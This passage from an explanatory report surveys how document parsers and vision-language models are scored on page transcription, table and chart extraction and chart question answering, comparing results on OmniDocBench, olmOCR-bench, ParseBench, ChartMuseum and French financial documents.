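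To grade an output, a program collects its tables and uses nearby headings and captions to find the one that belongs to the chart. It then looks for a cell with the expected value and checks that the labels belong to that cell's row or column. The score is the share of points that pass. Swapping a table's rows and columns doesn't change its score, unlike under record match.

If the chart prints a value, the output has to match it exactly. Otherwise the default tolerance is 1%. The 2024 bar in the Harrow Mills chart stands for $4.98 million, so any reading from about $4.93 million to $5.03 million passes. That range includes both careful readings described earlier, $4.95 million and $5 million. Under the 5% rule of relaxed accuracy, anything from about $4.73 million to $5.23 million would pass.

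The 1% tolerance applies to the value, not the length of the axis, so the test is much stricter for short bars. If the axis runs from zero to $5 million over 1,000 pixels, each pixel represents $5,000. The permitted error for a $200,000 bar is $2,000, less than half a pixel. A model would need some luck to pass under the default tolerance, though annotators can set a wider one for such a point.

Other benchmarks compare the whole recovered table with a complete reference. Heakl, Sohail and colleagues (2025), in *KITAB-Bench*, do this for 576 charts in Arabic. Most of their chart score depends on naming the chart's type and topic correctly and on recovering its data. For the data they use the Jaccard index:

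Jaccard index = matching cells / all distinct cells in the two tables

Their charts are synthetic. A language model generated the data first and then the code to draw it, so a complete reference table existed from the start. For a chart in a real annual report, someone would have to estimate every value by eye, so the reference would contain errors. This is a good reason for ParseBench to use spot checks.

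Spot checks miss errors in the values they don't cover. A chart with ten lines over 20 months has 200 values, and a parser could get the ten checked values right and make up the other 190. A full comparison would catch that, but it also penalises reasonable differences in detail. If the reference has 12 monthly values and a parser returns four correct ones for the ends of the quarters, only a third of the values match. With spot checks, the same output could score anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on which months the annotators chose.

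When column names don't agree exactly, Heakl and colleagues accept those that are at least 80% similar. This allows "Revenues" to match "Revenue", but it could also wrongly match "Revenue 2024" with "Revenue 2025", which share 11 of their 12 characters.

Heakl and colleagues also use the Jaccard index for ordinary tables in CSV, a plain format with commas between the cells. It wouldn't help with the two-row example. A scores 0.64 and B 0.20 if matching cells must be in the same position, and both score 1 if position doesn't count. The choice of score and format also affects how good a model seems. On their tables, GPT-4o got 86 out of 100 with HTML output and TEDS, but 66 with CSV output and the Jaccard index. Because both the format and the score changed, the gap is little guide to how well the model read the tables.

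### Matching the blocks of a page

A full page may contain paragraphs, tables and formulas, and each needs its own score. In OmniDocBench, one of the main benchmarks for page transcription, Ouyang and colleagues therefore divide the output before grading it. A program first extracts tables, displayed formulas and code from the parser's Markdown. It treats the rest as text and splits it into paragraphs, usually at blank lines. It then pairs each predicted block with a reference block. If the parser divided a paragraph differently from the reference, the program tries merging neighbouring paragraphs for as long as the match improves.

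Text gets an edit distance and tables get TEDS. Formulas get a score called CDM (character detection matching), which renders both formulas as images and compares the characters in them. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, which applies the OmniDocBench method to its own pages, writes out the composite:

overall = (100 × (1 − text edit distance) + formula score + table score) / 3

Reading order has a separate score, based on the sequence of text blocks, and no longer counts toward the composite score. In the 2024 paper, the overall score was the average of four edit distances, for text, formulas, tables and reading order.

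Leaving reading order out of the composite score can change which model ranks first. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, the general model GLM-5.3-Flash has the best composite, 79.7, and the specialist parser TeleOCR has 78.6. On reading order, GLM-5.3-Flash scores 60.4 and TeleOCR 75.1. If reading order counted as a fourth equal part of the composite, TeleOCR would lead by 77.7 to 74.9. Wrong order can join halves of unrelated sentences on a newspaper page or in a two-column report, so reading order is worth checking whenever the documents have complex layouts.

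The composite score's equal weights may not suit the user. Formulas make up a third of the score, but the invoices a bank processes contain hardly any. Swapped table headings lower the score very little, because the table metric, TEDS, is based on how many edits the table needs relative to its size.

Ouyang and colleagues exclude headers, footers, page numbers, footnotes and captions from the scores, because models handle them so differently. This is fair to the models, but some of that content matters in financial reports. If the annotators treated the words "in thousands of dollars" above a table as a caption, a parser could drop them without penalty.

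OmniDocBench also grades only single pages, so it doesn't test whether a parser can handle tables that continue onto another page. The second half of a long table often has no headings. A parser that copies it faithfully gets full marks for that page, even though a reader of the output can't tell, for example, which year each column refers to. *MPDocBench-Parse* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whole documents for this reason. Its reference joins the parts of each divided table, and it uses TEDS to check whether the parser did the same. The overall result combines this table score with scores for divided paragraphs, figure locations, heading hierarchy and reading order.

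The matching step can go badly wrong. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in version 1.5 of OmniDocBench where the reference treated a formula of several lines as one block. A parser that produced identical LaTeX but split it into separate lines scored nearly zero instead of full marks, because the program could match only one of those lines to the reference. A parser that presented a dense block of text as a table got nothing for that block, because no text remained to match.

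Version 1.6 leaves the reference unchanged and looks for the division of the output that scores highest. It splits formulas at line breaks and tries every way of joining neighbouring pieces, so a four-line formula has eight possible divisions. It also converts a table back into plain text where the reference has text. According to Wang and colleagues, two of Google's general models gained substantially from the new matching, so part of their earlier deficit came from the grader.

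Other mismatches remain. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bilingual word list, which could equally be lines of text or a two-column table, and say that even human annotators may disagree about which it is. *NVIDIA Nemotron Parse 1.1* (2025) reports a similar problem with notation. That parser writes simple formulas in ordinary Markdown and loses marks for them on OmniDocBench even when they are correct.

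These scores also influence how developers build parsers. In the last stage of training MinerU2.5-Pro, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model directly with the benchmark's measures, including TEDS for tables. Such training does very little to discourage swapped headings, which lower the score by 0.04 or less in a table like the example.

### Pass/fail tests

*olmOCR-bench*, from Poznanski and colleagues, doesn't compare the output with a full transcription. It asks specific questions about each page, in the way that programmers test software. *olmOCR 2* (2025) lists five kinds of test:

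- a given phrase appears in the output;
- a given phrase, such as a page number or running header, does not appear;
- one passage comes before another;
- a table cell with a given value has the right neighbour or heading;
- a formula looks the same as the reference when a program called KaTeX renders it.

Each test passes or fails, and the score is the share of tests passed. The main advantage is that harmless differences need not affect the score. For instance, a caption may come before or after the main text, as long as it doesn't interrupt a sentence, whereas edit distance would penalise one of those positions. Developers can also see exactly what went wrong from a failed test, which they can't from a TEDS of 0.83.

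The result depends heavily on which relations the tests check. In the two-row table, a test that 120 is under 2024 correctly fails A and passes B. A test that 120 is to the left of 150 wrongly passes A and fails B. A test that 80 is below 120 passes both. Zhang and colleagues criticise the table tests as too coarse because they check relations between cells but not merged cells or multi-level headings.

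The benchmark also tests only a little of each page. It has just over 7,000 tests for about 1,400 pages, according to *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), or about five per page. A page of accounts can easily contain 100 figures, so a parser can misread most of them and still pass every test on that page. This matters less for the overall score, because a careless parser will fail many tests across the 1,400 pages.

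Pass/fail tests don't eliminate arguments over notation either. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) examines the 440 formula tests that the OCRia-1 parser failed on pages from scientific papers. In 143 of them, nearly a third, the output rendered to the same formula as the reference but used a form of LaTeX that the test didn't expect. The report says that counting those as passes would raise the parser's score in that category by about five points, to 89.9. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for French PDF-to-Markdown Conversion* (2026) includes a similar audit of failed tests. It attributes many of the table failures to the model, often because the output contained no table, and others to mistakes in the benchmark or ambiguous annotation.

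ParseBench uses the same idea for running text but with far more tests. Zhang and colleagues have people correct a full transcription of each page, and a program uses it to generate about 290 text and formatting tests per page. The tests check for missing and invented sentences, repeated passages and sentences in the wrong order. Order counts half as much as correct text. One test compares how often each digit occurs on the page. It detects a 6 misread as an 8 but not two swapped digits, because the counts stay the same. If revenue of 48,213 became 43,218, only the tests on whole words and sentences could detect the error.

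Formatting has separate tests because it can change the meaning. If a price list shows $49.99 crossed out next to $39.99 and the parser drops the line through the old price, both prices look valid. ParseBench tests for missing styling and for wrongly added styling, then combines the two pass rates. Zhang and colleagues say that their formula penalises added styling more heavily, but the printed formula penalises missing styling more, so either the formula or the description is wrong. A parser that passes all the tests for missing styling and half of those for added styling scores 0.83, and swapping the two rates lowers the score to 0.56.

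ParseBench also tests whether a parser can show where on the page each piece of content came from, which an auditor may need to know. An element passes only if the parser finds the right region, labels it correctly (as a table or a page header, for example) and attaches the right text. For most elements, the text counts as right if its word overlap with the reference, measured by F1, is at least 0.8. A 100-word paragraph can therefore pass with 20 wrong words, possibly including the amount an auditor wants to trace.

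## Model comparisons on page transcription

Researchers usually compare document parsers by having them transcribe the same pages and ranking them by score. The scores depend heavily on the choice of pages. One small parser scores 95.7 on the best-known benchmark but 75.9 on another that uses the same scoring formula.

### OmniDocBench

*RankShift* (2026), a study of unstable parser rankings, calls OmniDocBench the "gold-standard benchmark" for document parsing. Ouyang and colleagues took its pages from varied sources, including academic papers, textbooks, handwritten notes and newspapers. Zhang and colleagues report that business documents make up only 6% of the 1,355 pages in version 1.5, or about 80 pages, all from financial reports. They also note that 62% of the pages are in Chinese.

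In April 2026, Wang and colleagues published version 1.6. It keeps the 1,355 pages, adds 296 hard ones chosen from material on which three parsing models disagreed, and matches output to the reference more flexibly. Their own parser, MinerU2.5-Pro, scored 95.69 with only 1.2 billion parameters. Several others have since scored higher. The component scores in *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) average 96.3, and *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* gives 96.74. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives 96.83 for its own parser and 96.87 for a rival, TeleOCR. The highest of these figures, 96.96, is from *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (October 2026).

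Nearly half of MinerU2.5-Pro's apparent 5.5-point gain over its predecessor, which has the same architecture, seems to come from a change in scoring. *MinerU2.5* (2025) reported 90.67 for the older model. On the original 1,355 pages with the new matching, the older model scores 93.23 and MinerU2.5-Pro scores 96.12.

The benchmark also no longer separates the best parsers well. In April, the top three scored within half a point of one another on the original pages. The gaps were slightly wider on the hard pages, where MinerU2.5-Pro scored 94.1 and the next two parsers scored 92.0, but MinerU2.5-Pro's score was only two points lower than on the original pages. Errors in the reference annotations make small gaps even less meaningful. *WeVisDoc* (2026) cites an audit of version 1.5 that confirmed 2,580 annotation errors among 21,353 scored blocks, or about one for every eight blocks.

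Wang and colleagues had an unusual advantage because they wrote version 1.6 and also competed on it. They chose their mix of training data partly by how much each task counts toward the overall score. However, they kept the hard pages out of training. The final training stage used the benchmark's own measures as rewards but added only 0.45 points, so direct training on those measures explains little of the 95.69.

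A score of 95.69 is further from perfect than it sounds. The text part of the score reflects an edit distance of 0.036, equivalent to about 110 wrong characters on a page of 3,000. Some of those edits come from the grader pairing blocks badly rather than from misread letters.

### Other pages, lower scores

Page transcription is still far from solved, although OmniDocBench is close to saturated. Parsers that score above 95 on OmniDocBench score well below that on other clean pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* applies the OmniDocBench scoring formula to PureDocBench, a set of newly generated pages. On the clean versions, MinerU2.5-Pro scores 75.9, TeleOCR 87.2 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 64.5. These specialized parsers may have learned patterns that suit OmniDocBench, but the new pages also seem to be harder for all models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, scores 70.0 on them, while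 Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9 on OmniDocBench 1.6.

Scores on olmOCR-bench, which uses pass/fail tests, also leave more room for improvement. LlamaIndex's *Best Vision Language Models for Document Parsing in 2026* (2026) lists developer-reported scores of 82.4 for olmOCR 2 and 76.3 for DeepSeek-OCR 2. The Allen Institute for AI makes both olmOCR 2 and the benchmark. Scores on old scans of mathematics have risen especially fast. MinerU2.5 led that category in September 2025 with 54.6, and olmOCR 2, released a month later, has 82.3. Zhang and colleagues report that 42% of the benchmark's pages come from mathematics papers on one preprint site, so it is a poor guide to how well models transcribe invoices.

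*FinixDoc* (2026) introduces FinixDocBench, a set of financial pages that includes photographed documents. It argues that OmniDocBench mostly tests basic parsing of fairly clean digital pages. Its main measure on OmniDocBench is a score that leaves out formulas, which is sensible for finance. In the April results, averaging only text and tables gives MinerU2.5-Pro 94.9 and Gemini 3 Pro 91.4, a gap only slightly wider than with formulas.

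### ParseBench

ParseBench, published in April 2026, covers business documents much better. LlamaIndex makes ParseBench and its successor, and also sells LlamaParse, the parser that ranks first on both.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on the benchmark, which has 2,078 pages and 169,011 test rules. More than half of the table pages come from American insurance filings, and another fifth from public financial documents. The 568 chart pages come from only 99 documents, so a few companies' chart styles may have a large influence. Most of the rules, about 147,000, concern running text, but they don't dominate the overall score, which is a plain average across five abilities.

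| System | Overall | Text | Tables | Charts | Formatting | Visual grounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaParse Agentic | 84.9 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 78.1 | 85.2 | 80.6 |
| LlamaParse Cost Effective | 71.9 | 88.0 | 73.2 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0 | 86.2 | 89.9 | 64.8 | 58.4 | 56.0 |
| Reducto | 67.8 | 86.4 | 70.3 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 62.0 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 28.2 | 64.2 | 55.2 |
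| Azure Document Intelligence | 59.6 | 84.9 | 86.0 | 1.6 | 51.9 | 73.8 |
| Dots OCR 1.5 | 55.8 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 0.9 | 47.0 | 55.8 |
| Extend | 55.8 | 84.1 | 85.1 | 1.6 | 47.4 | 60.7 |
| Docling | 50.6 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 52.8 | 1.0 | 66.1 |
| Google Cloud Document AI | 50.4 | 83.7 | 55.1 | 1.4 | 50.5 | 61.3 |
| AWS Textract | 47.9 | 74.8 | 84.6 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.8 | 82.3 | 69.8 | 30.1 | 45.8 | 6.2 |
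| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.2 | 78.7 | 77.2 | 13.8 | 49.4 | 6.7 |
| LandingAI | 45.2 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 10.9 | 27.9 | 25.1 |

Text scores barely predict chart scores. Dots OCR 1.5 has the best text score, 90.0, and the worst chart score, 0.9. Docling has the worst text score but is one of only five systems that score above 50 on charts.

The overall ranking is therefore useful only to a reader who needs all five abilities about equally. Leaving out charts moves Azure Document Intelligence from sixth place to second, with an average of 74.2. A company that processes contracts and invoices could easily reject a suitable parser because of its overall score.

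Zhang and colleagues kept the cost of running the general models to about one US cent per page where possible. More reasoning raised their scores somewhat. Gemini 3 Flash gained about four points for four times the cost, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about eight. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 13 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash at its lowest reasoning setting but scored lower.

### ParseBench-2

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more than doubled the collection, to 4,317 pages, and tested 44 configurations of newer systems. It added reading forms as a sixth ability and replaced the spot checks on charts with complete data tables.

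The scoring is also new. Each page gets the lower of two numbers, a score for how much content the parser recovered and a cap that falls with every serious error. An error that could mislead a reader, such as a wrong amount, should cost an otherwise correct page at least ten points, however long the page is. In one example, a parser invented a table of percentages. The old text score was 98.6 both for that output and for a faithful one, while the new scores are 58.7 and 100. (Visual grounding has no cap.)

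The table shows 12 of the 44 configurations. Costs are in US dollars per 1,000 pages, and Doulcet and colleagues did not measure them for models that users run on their own hardware.

| System | Overall | Text | Tables | Charts | Formatting | Visual grounding | Forms | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaParse Agentic Plus | 90.1 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 87.5 | 81.8 | 28 |
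| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 74.1 | 89.4 | 86.2 | 77.8 | 65 |
| LlamaParse Cost Effective | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 73.1 | 91.9 | 88.6 | 81.2 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 84.2 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 68.2 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 27 |
| Reducto | 83.9 | 81.9 | 84.9 | 89.1 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 80.9 | 30 |
| Infinity-Parser2 Pro | 77.1 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 55.6 | 78.8 | 82.4 | 74.0 | – |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 75.6 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 64.0 | 79.0 | 82.2 | 71.1 | – |
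| Muse Ember 1.0 | 74.5 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 60.5 | 86.0 | 43.8 | 77.5 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 74.3 | 87.4 | 92.2 | 46.7 | 88.4 | 51.9 | 79.0 | 12 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 57.5 | 79.4 | 70.1 | 68.1 | – |
| Mistral OCR 4.1 | 67.8 | 85.1 | 81.8 | 1.2 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 61.6 | 81.6 | 36.7 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 63.5 | 69.0 | – |

LlamaParse's lead deserves some caution because LlamaIndex's staff chose the pages, decided how serious each type of error is and set the weights. The lead also depends heavily on charts. Without them, LlamaParse Agentic Plus is ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.5 points instead of 4.4, and on text and tables alone, Claude Opus 5.5 leads by about one point. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra ran at low reasoning settings, which may have held them back. The test cases are public, though, and LlamaIndex advises readers to try 50 of their own pages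 before they trust any of its figures.

Small differences between adjacent parsers in the ranking mean little. For 7 of the 18 adjacent pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The intervals account only for the choice of documents, not for variation between runs, because Doulcet and colleagues ran each system once.

For financial work, the 319 pages of financial tables are more informative than the overall score. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 96.3 on them, GPT-6.1 Terra 95.4, Gemini 4 Argon 94.2 and LlamaParse Agentic Plus 93.7. GPT-6.1 Terra ranks far down overall because it does poorly on charts and visual grounding, but it looks like a bargain for someone who only wants the tables from financial statements. But on a separate set of tables with complex headers, it scores 72.0, compared with 84.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 90.3 for LlamaParse Agentic Plus. A buyer would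 need to check how many of their own tables have several layers of headers.

### Small specialists and large general models

On OmniDocBench, small specialist parsers beat general vision-language models many times their size. In the April results, GLM-OCR, with 0.9 billion parameters, scored 95.2. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9, and Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, scored 89.8.

A second test by Wang and colleagues suggests where Qwen3-VL lost points. They cut each block out of the page in advance, so the models only had to transcribe the crop. Qwen3-VL's text edit distance was 0.063 on whole pages and 0.021 on crops, while MinerU2.5-Pro's was 0.036 and 0.019. On crops, the general model read text almost as well as the specialist, so most of its deficit on text must have come from dividing the page or from how the grader matched the pieces. On tables, Qwen3-VL remained behind even with crops,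 scoring 87.6 against 92.5 on the hard pages.

ParseBench-2 reverses the order at the top. Its best open-weight specialist, Infinity-Parser2 Pro, is more than eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The extra abilities that ParseBench-2 tests don't fully explain the specialists' lower scores, because MinerU2.5-Pro is also far behind on text and tables, though its table score counts some pages that failed for technical reasons as zero. The specialists are closer to the cheap general models. Muse Ember 1.0 and MinerU2.5-Pro are only about a point apart overall, but Muse Ember is much better at text and tables, while MinerU2.5-Pro is much better at showing where on the page each item came from.

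Price is a weak guide to accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 16 times as much per page as LlamaParse Cost Effective but scores only one point higher overall. GPT-6 Luna costs about $1 per 1,000 pages and scores 73.5. Running a small specialist model on one's own hardware may be cheaper still. The olmOCR project claims its system costs less than $200 per million pages, or 20 cents per 1,000, but users have to set up and maintain it themselves.

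Vendors' own comparisons may cover only some of the abilities in ParseBench. *Cohere Parse 5 loses the benchmark on points* (Kerner, 2026) describes a parser from Cohere that has 2.3 billion parameters and costs $1.50 per 1,000 pages. Cohere reports a ParseBench score of 79.2 for it, against 84.4 for the general model GPT-5.5, but both figures average only the scores for tables, text and formatting. Azure Document Intelligence scores 69.3 in Cohere's comparison but averages 74.3 on the same three abilities in the original ParseBench paper, possibly because of a different version or setting. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* leaves out visual grounding because its parser doesn't return positions on the page. A "ParseBench score" can therefore be an average of three, four or five abilities, and a parser's average usually rises when its developer omits the weakest one.

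### Causes of low scores and the value of high ones

Qwen3.8 27B scores only 36.7 on tables in ParseBench-2, which LlamaIndex treats as a clear example of a general VLM that describes tables well but rebuilds them badly. General VLMs as a group don't have this weakness, since Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both score above 92 on the same pages. Even Qwen3.8 27B may not have it, as it averages 84.2 on PureDocBench's tables, including the degraded pages. LlamaIndex also mentions an outside run in which turning on reasoning raised the model's overall ParseBench-2 score from 61.6 to 73.4. The low table score may therefore have more to do with the settings or the output format than with reading. Testing this would require varying the settings and the output format separately.

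Chart scores near zero are usually easier to explain. Doulcet and colleagues say that most of these systems don't extract chart data by default. Cohere deliberately left this out of its parser, which describes a chart in words and leaves the agent to inspect the image. Where chart extraction is optional, turning it on can raise the score a great deal. One of Reducto's parsers went from 25.2 to 73.6, but its cost rose from $10 to $64 per 1,000 pages, and the typical time for a chart page rose from three seconds to four minutes.

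A higher score doesn't always mean safer output either. Mistral OCR 4.1's annotation mode raises its chart score from 1.2 to 29.8 and its overall score from 67.8 to 72.5, but it also raises the average number of critical errors per page from 2.0 to 7.1. A wrong value in a neat table is harder to notice than a missing chart when someone compares the output with the page, so an accountant might prefer the mode with the lower score.

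Even the best systems make critical errors often. LlamaParse Agentic Plus averages 0.63 per page and Claude Opus 5.5 averages 0.75. At the lower rate, a transcription of a 100-page report would contain about 60 errors that could mislead a reader, though a typical report would probably have fewer because the benchmark favours difficult pages. It is not known how many of those errors would lead to a wrong answer or a bad decision, a question Doulcet and colleagues leave to future work.

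## Model comparisons on questions about charts, tables and financial reports

A transcription can contain dozens of errors that never affect the person who uses it. Question-answering tests score only the answer to each question, so errors elsewhere on the page don't count. The scores depend heavily on which questions are chosen. One of the best-known tests became too easy for strong models within three years.

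### The early tests

Most answers in DocVQA (2020) are printed on the page. The questions in ChartQA (2022) are about charts, which come from only four sources, including Statista and the OECD, according to *ChartLens* (2025). Crowd workers wrote some of the questions, and a language model generated others from people's summaries of the charts. Some questions need arithmetic, and others are about visual features such as colour or height.

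FinQA and TAT-QA (both 2021) test financial arithmetic using a table and some accompanying text from a company's report. The table is also supplied as text, so neither benchmark tests reading from a page. TAT-DQA (2022) asks this kind of question about the original document pages. The calculations are short. *FinMMDocR* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) reports that a question in CodeTAT-QA, a set based on TAT-QA, needs about two values and one calculation.

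By early 2025, ChartQA no longer separated strong models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5% and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, scored 89.5%. *ChartQAPro* attributes this to ChartQA's narrow range of material. Most charts are bar, line or pie charts with the values printed on them, and most questions need only a look-up or a simple sum.

### Harder questions about charts

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) suspected that some models did well on the older tests because they had trained on very similar material. They took 174 questions from three existing benchmarks and wrote new questions about the same charts. Proprietary models scored about the same on the new questions, but SPHINX V2, an open model, fell from 63.2% to 28.7%.

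The CharXiv benchmark uses 2,323 charts from scientific papers. Each chart has four descriptive questions, on details such as the title, an axis label or the number of lines. One of the four asks for something the chart doesn't contain. Each chart also has one reasoning question, which requires comparing or estimating values. GPT-4o scored 84.5% on the descriptive questions, close to the human score of 92.1%, but its 47.1% on the reasoning questions was far below the human score of 80.5%.

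The average score on descriptive questions doesn't show how poorly most models count the labels on an axis. A model can evidently read every label and still be unable to count them. Asked how many labelled ticks the axes have, people were right 92.9% of the time and GPT-4o 59.8%, while 20 of the 24 models tested scored below 10%.

ChartQAPro uses more varied material, with 1,948 questions about 1,341 charts from 157 websites, including dashboards and infographics. Besides ordinary questions, it has multiple-choice questions, claims to judge true or false, hypothetical questions, short conversations and questions that can't be answered from the chart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the 21 models tested, with 55.8%, compared with 90.5% on ChartQA. GPT-4o scored 41.7%, and the best open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 37.2%.

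The fall is hard to interpret because so many things changed between the two tests. Unfamiliar layouts don't seem to be the main reason, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on dashboards (57.4%) and infographics (59.3%) than on ordinary charts (54.6%). The prompt made a large difference, as the model scored only 43.6% when it had to answer immediately instead of working through the problem in steps.

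The human score of 85.0% comes from one graduate student, who answered 50 questions in each of five categories. It is a simple average of the five category scores, whereas the models' scores give more weight to the larger categories. With the same weighting, the student would get 84.0%, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but another person might have scored several points higher or lower.

*ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate questions that need visual judgement from those that a model can answer from printed text. It defines reading a "37%" label on a pie slice as textual reasoning, and judging that an unlabelled bar reaches about 37 on the axis as visual reasoning. Thirteen researchers wrote its 1,162 questions without help from a language model, spending about 20 minutes on each, including review. They avoided questions that require estimating a number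 from an unlabelled mark, so the grader can mark each answer right or wrong without allowing a margin of error.

Some questions need both kinds of reasoning. One diagram traces 8.3 billion tonnes of plastic from production to disposal, and the question is how much was recycled before it was incinerated. Models have to calculate the answer from the percentages shown. The diagram shows that 6% of the plastic entered recycling and 1% went back into use. Discarded plastic makes up 59% of the total, but only 55% was discarded after a single use, so the other 4% must have been recycled first. Subtracting the 1% and the 4% from the 6% leaves 1%, or 0.083 billion tonnes. OpenAI's o3 didn't subtract the 4% and answered about 0.4 billion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered that the chart didn't contain the information.

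Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, at 63.0%. It got 87.8% of the textual questions right but only 53.3% of the visual ones. The gap was similar for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the two best open models, which scored 68.3% and 30.4%. People got 56 out of 57 visual questions right. Longer reasoning hardly helped the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, went from 60.3% to 61.7% with extended thinking.

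| Test | People | Best model at publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CharXiv, descriptive | 92.1% | 84.5% (GPT-4o) |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 80.5% | 47.1% (GPT-4o) |
| ChartQAPro | 85.0% | 55.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| ChartMuseum, all questions | 93.0% | 63.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| ChartMuseum, visual questions | 98.2% | 53.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The human score on ChartMuseum comes from the majority vote of three people on a sample of 100 questions. Individuals scored between 76% and 96%, so the vote corrects some careless mistakes a single analyst would make.

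Tang and colleagues also generated charts with no text, so models could not rely on reading. In one task, the model had to pick out the histograms with a long tail to the left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell steadily as the number of histograms rose from four to nine, while people's accuracy barely changed.

### Scores in 2026

Models have since caught up with people on ChartMuseum. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, a post about models that Anthropic released in June 2026, gives Claude Mythos 5 a score of 85.9% without Python tools and 93.2% with them. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, scored 80.7% without tools and 92.2% with them. (The post labels each pair of scores the other way round, but it also says that tools narrow the differences between models, which fits only the order given here.) Tools may have helped so much more than extended thinking did in 2025 because a model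 can use them to enlarge part of a chart or measure it in pixels.

Progress on ChartQAPro has almost stopped. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.4% without tools, Mythos Preview 71.2% and Mythos 5 71.6%. With tools, all three scored between 72% and 74%, well below the graduate student's score. Since Mythos 5 clearly improved on ChartMuseum, the questions may explain the plateau more than the models do. When the people who built ChartQAPro checked each other's answers, they initially agreed on only 66% of them. They resolved the disagreements, but a question that two experts answer differently can easily have more than one defensible answer.

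The CharXiv figures above date from 2024 and are of little use for judging current models. Developers are also moving on to other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes Chartography in its multimodal section instead of these three chart benchmarks. Surge AI's *Chartography* covers charts that specialists use, such as candlestick charts of share prices and survival curves in medical studies.

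Models still have plenty of room to improve on Chartography. Surge AI lists scores of 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71% for GPT-6 Astra, 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Gemini 4 Argon at transcribing charts in ParseBench-2, but Gemini had a low reasoning setting there and a high one in Chartography. The two results therefore don't show that Claude is better at transcribing charts and Gemini at interpreting them.

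### Text, tables and charts in French investment documents

Ordinary financial documents contain simpler charts than those in Chartography, but some models still do poorly on them. *When Tables Go Crazy* (Mouilleron, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCRIBE FINANCE, a set of 1,204 questions about French fund prospectuses and the shorter information sheets that accompany them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 drafted the questions, and a financial expert rewrote or removed 75% of them. The paper tests six open models, and three language models grade each answer by majority vote.

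| Model | Text | Tables | Charts | Dialogue, correct earlier answers | Dialogue, model's own earlier answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.8 | 85.8 | 61.7 | 86.2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.4 | 80.0 | 45.3 | 73.8 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.0 | 85.0 | 48.4 | 73.8 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.0 | 85.8 | 46.1 | 70.8 | 50.8 |
| Pixtral-Large (124B) | 87.8 | 71.7 | 46.1 | 70.8 | 46.2 |
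| Pixtral-12B | 88.4 | 51.7 | 34.4 | 63.1 | 52.3 |

All six models scored between 87% and 90% on text. These scores don't measure how well the models read a page, because the researchers had already converted the documents into text. The models differed much more on tables and charts, which they received as images. The best three scored 85% or slightly more on tables, but Pixtral-12B got barely half of the questions right. Only Qwen3-VL-32B scored above 50% on charts.

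The comparison between tables and charts is more useful than the one with text. Gemma-3-12B matched Qwen3-VL-32B on tables but scored almost 16 points lower on charts, so a model that does well on tables may still do poorly on charts. With only 128 chart questions, each chart score has a margin of error of about eight points either way, but the gap between tables and charts is much larger than that for five of the six models. The exception is Pixtral-12B, which did poorly on both.

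These columns are a better basis for comparing models than the paper's overall averages. The paper lists Pixtral-Large's average as 55.2, but its six task scores, including one for a small group of special cases, average 64.4.

### Building on earlier answers

SCRIBE FINANCE includes dialogues of five to ten turns in which later questions depend on earlier ones. In one, the user asks for the maximum entry fee on €25,000 invested in a fund's A shares, then asks how the fee would differ for the I or R shares.

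Mouilleron and colleagues ran these dialogues twice, once with the correct answers to earlier questions in the conversation history and once with the model's own answers. The page image and questions were the same, so the difference in scores comes from the history. Every model scored 11 to 28 points lower with its own answers. Qwen3-VL-32B fell the furthest, from 86.2% to 58.5%, but still had the highest score.

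Suppose the A shares have an entry fee of 2% and the I shares have none, so the correct answer is €500 for both the first question and the difference. A model that misreads the fee as 3% will answer €750 to the first question and, if it reuses that figure, €750 for the difference, so one reading error leads to two wrong answers. The model could check the fee again because the image is still available, but the scores suggest that models seldom recover this way.

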